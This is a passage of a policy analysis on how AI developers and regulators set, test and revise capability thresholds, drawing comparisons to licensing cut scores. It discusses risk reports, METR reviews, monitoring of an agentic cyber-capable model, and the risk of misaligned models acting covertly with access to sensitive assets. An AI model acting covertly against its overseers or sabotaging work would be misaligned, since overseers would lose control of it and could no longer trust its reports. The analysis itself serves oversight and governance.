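The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

Suppose the ninefold yearly growth in effective compute comes from threefold growth in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency. If AI tools doubled the speed of efficiency gains alone, efficiency would improve ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 27-fold. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, that is one and a half times the normal rate, which falls short of the doubling that the threshold requires.

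In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than before. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, an idea the company admits has been hard to turn into something it can assess.

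The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons now describes a different kind of user. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the 2025 version, which referred to substantial help for moderately resourced state programs. Version 3.4 refers to a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, that could use a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, a fixed point of the kind discussed earlier.

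When NCSBN reviews the nursing standard, it announces a number that schools and candidates can compare with the previous one. Anthropic's thresholds have no such number, so outsiders must compare wordings to tell whether a revision raised or lowered the threshold. The July 2026 revision probably raised it, because it excluded a case that some readers would have counted.

### Risk reports on a calendar

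Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the evidence on the company's models' capabilities, the safeguards, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

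The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14, 2026, and covered models as of July 15. Its contents list includes sections on the two thresholds reworded since the previous report. The new definition of automated AI research was a week old on July 15.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's schedules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes something close to a cut score. Before each release that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", performance levels chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs further study. The same rule applies to large changes in how an existing model is used, such as releasing its weights.

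OpenAI checks the automated evaluations with occasional "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. These deep dives serve much the same purpose as the Angoff exercises that the Royal Colleges of Physicians hold every couple of years to check an equated pass mark, but OpenAI does not say how often it holds them. It also gives no interval for replacing evaluations, which it reassesses "as needed". It reviews the categories of risk it tracks periodically or when it learns something significant.

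Legal requirements led to more definite dates. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, it commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed,
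- a more capable model is due in less than a month, or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules.

OpenAI also expects to update a report earlier if something seriously undermines the case for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The six-month rule matters more when customers keep using an older model with better tools than when a company often replaces its best model. Each new model gets its own report, but an older model's abilities can grow without a new release.

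Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and defines them by tracing how a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities it would need. According to METR, Google DeepMind's policy was at version 3.0 in December 2025. METR counted it among the nine of twelve policies that address how often to run evaluations, and found that all twelve provide for their own revision. Because Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on paths to harm, it has a reason to review a threshold whenever a new path becomes plausible, whatever the latest test scores are.

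### What European and Californian rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code must assess their safety framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Reasons include a major change in how the developer builds models, safeguards that have become less effective, and a serious incident involving one of its own models or a similar one. The assessment must cover how the developer expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

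This resembles the combination of fixed dates and named events that established licensing programs use. The code adds a useful requirement that developers list, for each model, the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the model's safety report.

The code also requires developers to update a report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of their tests, meaning how well the results apply outside the test. This would seem to cover a benchmark whose answers have leaked, or one on which every recent model scores 100%. The code does not specify a replacement test or explain how to relate the new scores to the old ones.

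Under the code, developers must provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt only if its capabilities, tendencies and available tools or access have not changed, whereas OpenAI's exception requires only that its capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that gained access to new tools might therefore need a six-monthly update under the code but not under OpenAI's wording, though OpenAI's separate rule on increased risk could still require one.

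One provision requires a developer's risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the highest tier, the developer must therefore define another above it. Licensing has no equivalent, because a nursing board doesn't need a new standard when every candidate passes.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter also wanted the code reviewed on a schedule, and suggested an interval such as every two years. Separately, they urged the Commission to address the AI Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, for example by updating that threshold. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold resembles a cut score that stays fixed while the population changes,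 because it no longer picks out only the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their capability thresholds, and to review it every year. The law does not prescribe a particular threshold, so two companies can both meet the yearly deadline with different standards.

| | Running evaluations again | Replacing evaluations | Reviewing thresholds |
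|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For reports every three to six months, and for much stronger models | When the company chooses | No fixed date |
| OpenAI | Before covered releases, with a six-monthly decision on updating reports | As needed | Periodically, and possibly in the yearly framework assessment |
| EU code | Before release, and for most updates to reports | When evidence undermines the tests | In the assessment every 12 months or sooner |

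Only evaluations are scheduled at intervals as short as the time between models. The yearly assessments could lead to better thresholds, but they also cover security, staffing and compliance, so a developer could complete one without examining how it set a particular threshold.

### When a developer can no longer rule out a capability

Before the next review is due, developers often find that they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. This does not show that the model has reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI handled this situation differently in 2026.

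On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. But Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly stronger model, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

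Anthropic thus did much of what crossing the threshold would have required while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. That avoided a dispute over an uncertain measurement, and it worked because the required response was a written argument. It would be harder if the required response were to delay a release.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research, which was one of the two levels introduced in 2025. It still calls for an argument about misaligned models, but the condition is now that people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least moderate ability to act covertly. A company can establish some of this without an evaluation, because it knows what access it has given a model.

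METR (2026) had the same difficulty with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which it ran on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend from earlier models, some information from Anthropic and the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success.

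When a test is saturated, developers can estimate a model's capability from trends, much as a licensing board might expect this year's candidates to resemble last year's. But the estimate is least reliable when a model departs from the trend, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it acts as if the model has. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it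 acted as an agent.

The precautions used computing power and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, in response to both Astra and a separate security incident.

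On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen material from the test, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

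Astra did much better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed one level lower, at "High". But comparing Astra with one reference model is not enough to establish which score on the new version corresponds to a given score on the old one. The new version was also small. If a model solves half of 20 tasks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

OpenAI also used assessments led by experts, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to judge what the model could do against other systems. OpenAI reported the benchmark results for a version of Astra that has fewer limits than the default and is available through a restricted program for security work. These results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker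 might get from the model than results from a test with every safeguard on.

OpenAI reviewed the framework late. When the company published it in April 2025, it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and it had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need. On August 18, 2026, it still described a broader revision as future work. It set many of the requirements for Critical models in the same weeks that it was deciding whether it had such a model.

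The highest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's framework for legal compliance has nearly the same wording as the Critical level. If Astra has reached that tier, the European code seems to require OpenAI to define a higher one.

### What METR's reviews found

Outside reviewers can examine a threshold or a rule-out between a developer's scheduled reviews, and METR has done so repeatedly for Anthropic. METR (2026) describes reviewing the February 11 version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. In May, METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's first risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low.

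According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

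A reassuring result from a weak check, like one from a single new standard-setting panel, is poor evidence that nothing has changed. METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long its agreement applies. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, each more capable model puts that conclusion in doubt, regardless of when the next report is due.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

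A second review had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

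These reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the date the report covers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime, so the reviews did not cover its newest model. Under its formal procedure for external review, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy requires an external review when a report covers models past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

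## How often an AI capability trigger should be re-justified

Faster reviews and more frequent tests would help outside reviewers keep up with a developer's newest model, but they would not show whether a given score still warrants the response the developer attached to it. How often the developer should check this depends on which part of the trigger's justification is likely to fail.

### Why a replaced evaluation needs a link or a new justification

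The argument for checking whenever an evaluation changes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer acts on a score because of an argument with two steps. The score shows what the model can do, and a model that can do that may have reached the capability threshold.
2. The evidence for the step from score to ability concerns particular tasks. A line of 60% may rest on how well novices did on one set of 100 questions.
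3. A replacement evaluation has different tasks, so that evidence does not apply to it.
4. The developer can repair the step by finding which score on the new evaluation matches the old line, which is a link. It can also gather fresh evidence about the new tasks, which is a new justification.
5. Therefore, a developer that does neither has no reason to draw the line at one score on the new evaluation instead of another.

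Premise 3 is false if the developer draws both sets of tasks at random from one large pool. The old threshold then still applies, apart from sampling error. But developers usually replace an evaluation because models have saturated it and they want harder tasks.

Leaving the trigger unchanged in that case is dangerous. In the invented example of the developers Cedar and Maple, the old trigger of 60 corresponded to a score on evaluation B of 30 by one link and 45 by the other. One newer model scored 50 on B and above 95 on A. If Cedar had kept its trigger at 60 on B, it would have wrongly ruled out the capability, whereas using either link, even though they were disputed, would have put the model past the trigger.

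A trigger can also lose its justification when the evaluation stays the same. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a model reaches the threshold if its code spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The evaluators could test it against the security products that infrastructure operators use now or will install within a year. Once operators install better products, a 10% success rate against the old ones no longer represents the same danger.

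### Two ways to do without the link

Developers rarely rely on a single evaluation. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the evaluations in a suite overlap, because a strong model can fail one for an incidental reason and a weak model can pass one by luck. If a developer replaces one of four evaluations, the other three can still support a rule-out.

The overlap helps less when evaluations go wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of three evaluations has a 20% chance of ruling out a capability that a model has. All three will make this mistake 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if a single cause, such as weak elicitation, affects them all alike.

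Overlap also runs out. A much stronger model can saturate several evaluations at once, and a developer that replaces one of its four evaluations every quarter has none of the originals left after a year. Each new evaluation needs a cut score, and the obvious way to set one is to link it to the remaining evaluations by running the same models on all of them. Overlap therefore makes links easier to make and less urgent, but it doesn't replace them.

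Anthropic's policy satisfies premise 4 through new justifications, which argue from all the company's evidence instead of from preset tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The other way to avoid linking a new evaluation to the old one is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the developer cannot rule it out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, though it was not sure the model needed them. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but expected that models soon might. Acting early gave it time to test and refine the protections. If the safeguards apply whatever the score, the developer can leave a new evaluation unlinked.

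This works only for models that get the safeguards. If a model scores low on a new, harder evaluation and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, the developer is relying on a cut score and needs to justify where it is set.

Treating a threshold as crossed also becomes more burdensome at each level. Anthropic was able to build the ASL-3 safeguards, but some later ones may be out of reach for now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the company had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed. Doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. A developer in that position is likely to look hard for evidence that it has not crossed the threshold.

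The argument therefore holds only for new evaluations that a developer uses to rule out a capability. Each of these needs a link or a new justification.

### What growth between reviews implies

The argument for re-justifying a trigger on a fixed schedule starts from the speed of progress. If a capability measure doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. METR has estimated that its time horizon doubles about every three to seven months, with recent estimates near four.

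| Months between reviews (T) | Growth if D = 7 | Growth if D = 4 | Growth if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 36 | 35 times | 512 times | 4,096 times |

The bottom row uses the three years that NCSBN allows between reviews of the nursing standard. That interval suits nursing, but it would allow nine doublings at D = 4.

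These figures are a strong argument for testing models often, but a weaker one for re-justifying triggers often, because a trigger does not become wrong when models improve. If a model with a 16-hour time horizon would be dangerous, it would be equally dangerous this year or next. Capability growth affects the justification indirectly, by making evaluations obsolete and using up the safety margin.

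If capability doubles every D months, an evaluation that can measure models up to R times as capable as today's best lasts about D × log₂(R) months. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks was 214 minutes, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. That limit is 4.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or 2.2 doublings, which take just under nine months at D = 4. METR issued its warning about the 16-hour limit in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 came out. At that pace, a developer that relies on such a suite will need to replace it, and link the new suite to the old one, more than once a year.

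Suppose a developer leaves a safety margin by setting its trigger at a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. If capability doubles every D months, a model that reaches the trigger is two doublings, or 2D months, from that level. Testing every T months may detect this up to T months late, so in the worst case 2D − T months remain.

| Months between tests (T) | Months left if D = 7 | Months left if D = 4 | Months left if D = 3 |
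|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | −4 | −6 |

A negative figure means that models may have been past the dangerous level for that many months before anyone noticed. If new safeguards take three months to prepare, testing every three months is enough in all three columns, but testing every six months is enough only if D is 7.

The trigger itself needs a new justification when D changes. A developer that tested every six months had eight months to prepare when D was 7. When D fell to 4, the same trigger and tests left it two months, and the developer could not have learned this from the evaluation.

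A developer can respond by testing more often or by lowering the trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, quotes Google DeepMind's framework as allowing the company to run its early warning evaluations more often, or adjust their alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. If D fell to 2 months, tests every three months would leave one month. To recover the five months it had at D = 4 without testing more often, the developer would have to lower its trigger from a quarter of the dangerous level to a sixteenth.

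Under the European Commission's code, developers must provide most of the inputs to this calculation. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation, though they may choose its size.

AI capability often rises in steps, with each release, which a fixed calendar doesn't account for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that three to six months between risk reports is a long time when new models arrive every two months. But thezvi accepts that the reports make more sense alongside the separate analyses that Anthropic promises for much stronger models, and also notes that version 3.0 dropped the rule that tied new tests to growth in effective compute. If models are tested at each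 release, a calendar is mainly useful for catching gradual gains between releases from better tools and prompts.

### What frequent revision costs

The most practical objection to frequent testing is that rushed tests are worse. Anthropic said it doubled its interval in 2024 "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". By the growth formula, at D = 4, the measure grows by a further factor of 1.7 between tests if they are six months apart instead of three. The longer interval is safer only if rushed tests understate a model's ability by more than that, for example by measuring a ten-hour horizon as less than six hours. At D = 7, the break-even factor is about 1.3.

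Errors of that size are possible, since some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. But Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. If that judgment was right, the longer interval's drawbacks may have outweighed its benefits, at least at today's rate of growth. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post, called the new schedule weaker than the original and preferred a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

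Frequent replacement also makes results harder to compare. Gekker and colleagues warn that a suite whose contents keep changing may become "inconsistent or unreliable". Suppose each link has a random error of about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, which is roughly how far the result for OpenAI's o3 moved when METR revised its tasks. After four links, the typical error is √4 × 0.4 = 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. Within a year, a developer that replaced its evaluation every quarter would accumulate an error as large as three months of growth. Resetting the line with a new group of novices would stop the accumulation, but the developer would have to pay for the novices and accept their sampling error.

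### Thresholds rewritten by the company they bind

The most widely supported objection, which concerns thresholds rather than evaluations, is that a company that can rewrite a threshold after seeing its own model's results can avoid ever crossing it. thezvi sums up the new policy with "Oh, the goalposts you'll move" and writes that everything depends on trust because Anthropic "can change the contents at any time".

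The timing of several revisions adds to this suspicion. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a safeguard, though not a threshold, by narrowing the security standard that the model had to meet so that the standard no longer covered certain sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. In 2026, it dropped one AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that this threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and reworded the other a week before the cutoff date for a risk report. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and the dates do not establish a motive, but readers cannot tell whether it would have made the same changes if its models had been weaker.

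*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of major developers' policies. Of 306 changes that mattered to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Eight of the pairs came with the company's own account of the revision. Readers of those accounts could not have fully identified 64% of the changes that mattered, including additions. For about half of these, the account named the general subject but not the change. The accounts left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unidentified.

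Revisions tend to remove the numbers from thresholds in particular. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though in announcing it the company described its capability levels as sharpened.

Zhu's figures have limits. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than the author coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and a change that weakens a commitment can still be an improvement, as Anthropic's move to less frequent but more thorough tests might be.

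The 2026 rewording of the novel weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change makes a threshold easier or harder to reach. According to thezvi, version 3.0 referred to weapons with potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.4 refers to damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But it requires a model to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists through the whole process, which may make it harder. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, records that Anthropic called the change a clarification.

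### The defense of flexible thresholds

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably. They think it "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. They say Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind its competitors. It could invoke an escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They also expect today's frameworks to become unfit as capabilities grow, so they see continued revision as a virtue.

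Anthropic's early threshold for self-replication supports the defense. The company adopted it while still working out which threats mattered, and later concluded that models at that level would not need the stricter safeguards. By that judgment, if the threshold had stayed, effort would have gone to unnecessary protections.

The defense is more persuasive for safeguards than for thresholds. A company that cannot afford a safeguard has a reason to admit it will not build one, but the model is no less dangerous. Licensing boards face the same distinction when nurses are scarce, since vacancies do not change what patients need. Version 3.0 partly follows this distinction by listing thresholds separately from both what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. Crossing a threshold now has milder consequences for the company, so it has less reason to distort the wording.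 The drawback for everyone else is that the threshold no longer stops a release, which thezvi considers the policy's most important omission.

Williams and Freund caution that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A developer's admission that a threshold no longer fits is valuable only if outsiders can check it.

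### Which of licensing's safeguards have AI counterparts

Licensing bodies also revise their own standards, and the people involved may benefit from the result. A high cut score can protect practitioners from competition, and a high capability threshold protects a developer from restrictions. Both conflicts of interest favor raising the threshold, but setting it too high harms qualified candidates in licensing and the public in AI.

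| Safeguard | Licensing | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deciding body | A panel recommends, and a board or committee decides | The company's leaders propose and its board approves |
| Published reasons | An announcement gives the new number and the reason | Changelogs, plus legal duties in California and the EU |
| Dates set in advance | NCSBN reviews every three years | Yearly assessments of whole frameworks, with no date for a particular threshold |
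| Notice before a change applies | USMLE gave two weeks in 2025 | Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect |

Of the features of licensing practice, the separate body that decides the cut score has the weakest counterpart in AI. NCSBN does not employ the nurses it tests, whereas an AI company's board is responsible for the company's success. Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to the policy but doesn't need its approval. The European AI Office receives each updated framework within five business days and could compare versions, but the code doesn't require its approval before new thresholds take effect.

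California requires developers to justify a material change to their framework within 30 days, and the European code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both rules while individual changes stay hidden, and proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Marked-up comparisons of framework versions come close to such a list. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its comparison showed all five changes that mattered, while its written summaries failed to fully identify two of them. It published no such comparison for its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0. Licensing is not a perfect model for disclosure either, since NCSBN keeps its panels' results confidential.

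A different protection would be a common minimum that no company could revise alone. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe companies' current thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. They propose a shared method of measurement and shared minimums that companies could exceed but not undercut. For cyberattacks, they would base the minimum on expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success.

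Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success, or $50 million a year. With a model's help, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 8% of the time, which raises the damage to $120 million. A public release of the model adds $70 million of harm. If limiting access to vetted users cuts that by 70%, the model adds $21 million. Only the public release would exceed a floor of $50 million in added harm, so a change in who has access can call for a new justification even if the model and the evaluation stay the same.

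The inputs to a floor are too uncertain to justify recalculating it often. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They call their other values illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a floor for biological weapons. A floor recalculated every quarter would change mostly because of errors in its inputs, just as a cut score would if a program adopted each new panel's recommendation unchanged.

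### A scheme with three intervals

The link, the trigger and the threshold lose their justification for different reasons, which suggests reviewing them at different intervals. The scheme below is an inference from the arguments on links, growth and self-interest, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's uses it.

| Part | When to review it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Every time the developer replaces an evaluation | Which score on the new evaluation matches the old trigger? |
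| Trigger | Every six months, and when elicitation improves markedly | Does the trigger still leave time to prepare safeguards? |
| Threshold | Once a year on a date set in advance, and after listed events | Does the description still fit the danger? |

The developer would still test every model before using it widely, and at least every three months. That is testing and not re-justification.

The link between versions of an evaluation does not need to be redone on a schedule, because it fails only when the evaluation changes. A developer that cannot link the changed evaluation to the previous one should justify a new cut score directly or treat the threshold as crossed.

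A six-month review interval suits the trigger because estimates of D change quickly and few new models appear in a shorter time to estimate it from. The margin has to cover a change in D between reviews. If the trigger is a quarter of the dangerous level, tests run every three months and safeguards take three months to prepare, D can fall from 4 months to 3 before the developer runs short of time. The six-monthly reports that the European code generally requires would be a natural occasion for this review.

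Re-justifying the threshold every year leaves enough time to gather evidence about threats and is frequent enough to correct mistakes. A fixed date makes it harder to time a revision to a particular model's results. Events listed as reasons for an earlier review might include a serious incident, a plausible new path to harm, or a change in who can use the model. Whenever the wording changes, the developer should apply the old and new versions to its current models and publish both results. If a model has crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers will know that the rewording made the difference.

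The margin is the least certain part of the scheme. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because it could not say how large a buffer should be, and setting the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level is no better justified. The doubling time is also uncertain because it comes from evaluations that saturate, and a dangerous skill may grow faster than the general measure. A single release that makes a model eight times as capable could take it past both the trigger and the dangerous level, and no review interval would give a warning.

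The three parts are also harder to separate in practice than in a table. A developer often writes a new evaluation because it has come to understand a threat differently, and that puts the threshold in doubt too. At D = 4, a measure can grow eightfold between yearly threshold reviews, so the scheme depends heavily on the list of events. The company itself would usually decide whether a listed event had happened. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need access to unreleased models and their results.

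Nobody has tested whether re-justifying triggers on any schedule leads to better decisions. Even with decades of records, licensing programs have not shown that reviewing cut scores every three years works better than every five. Developers would be adopting these intervals based on arithmetic, and every link, novice group and review would take time from the people who run the evaluations.
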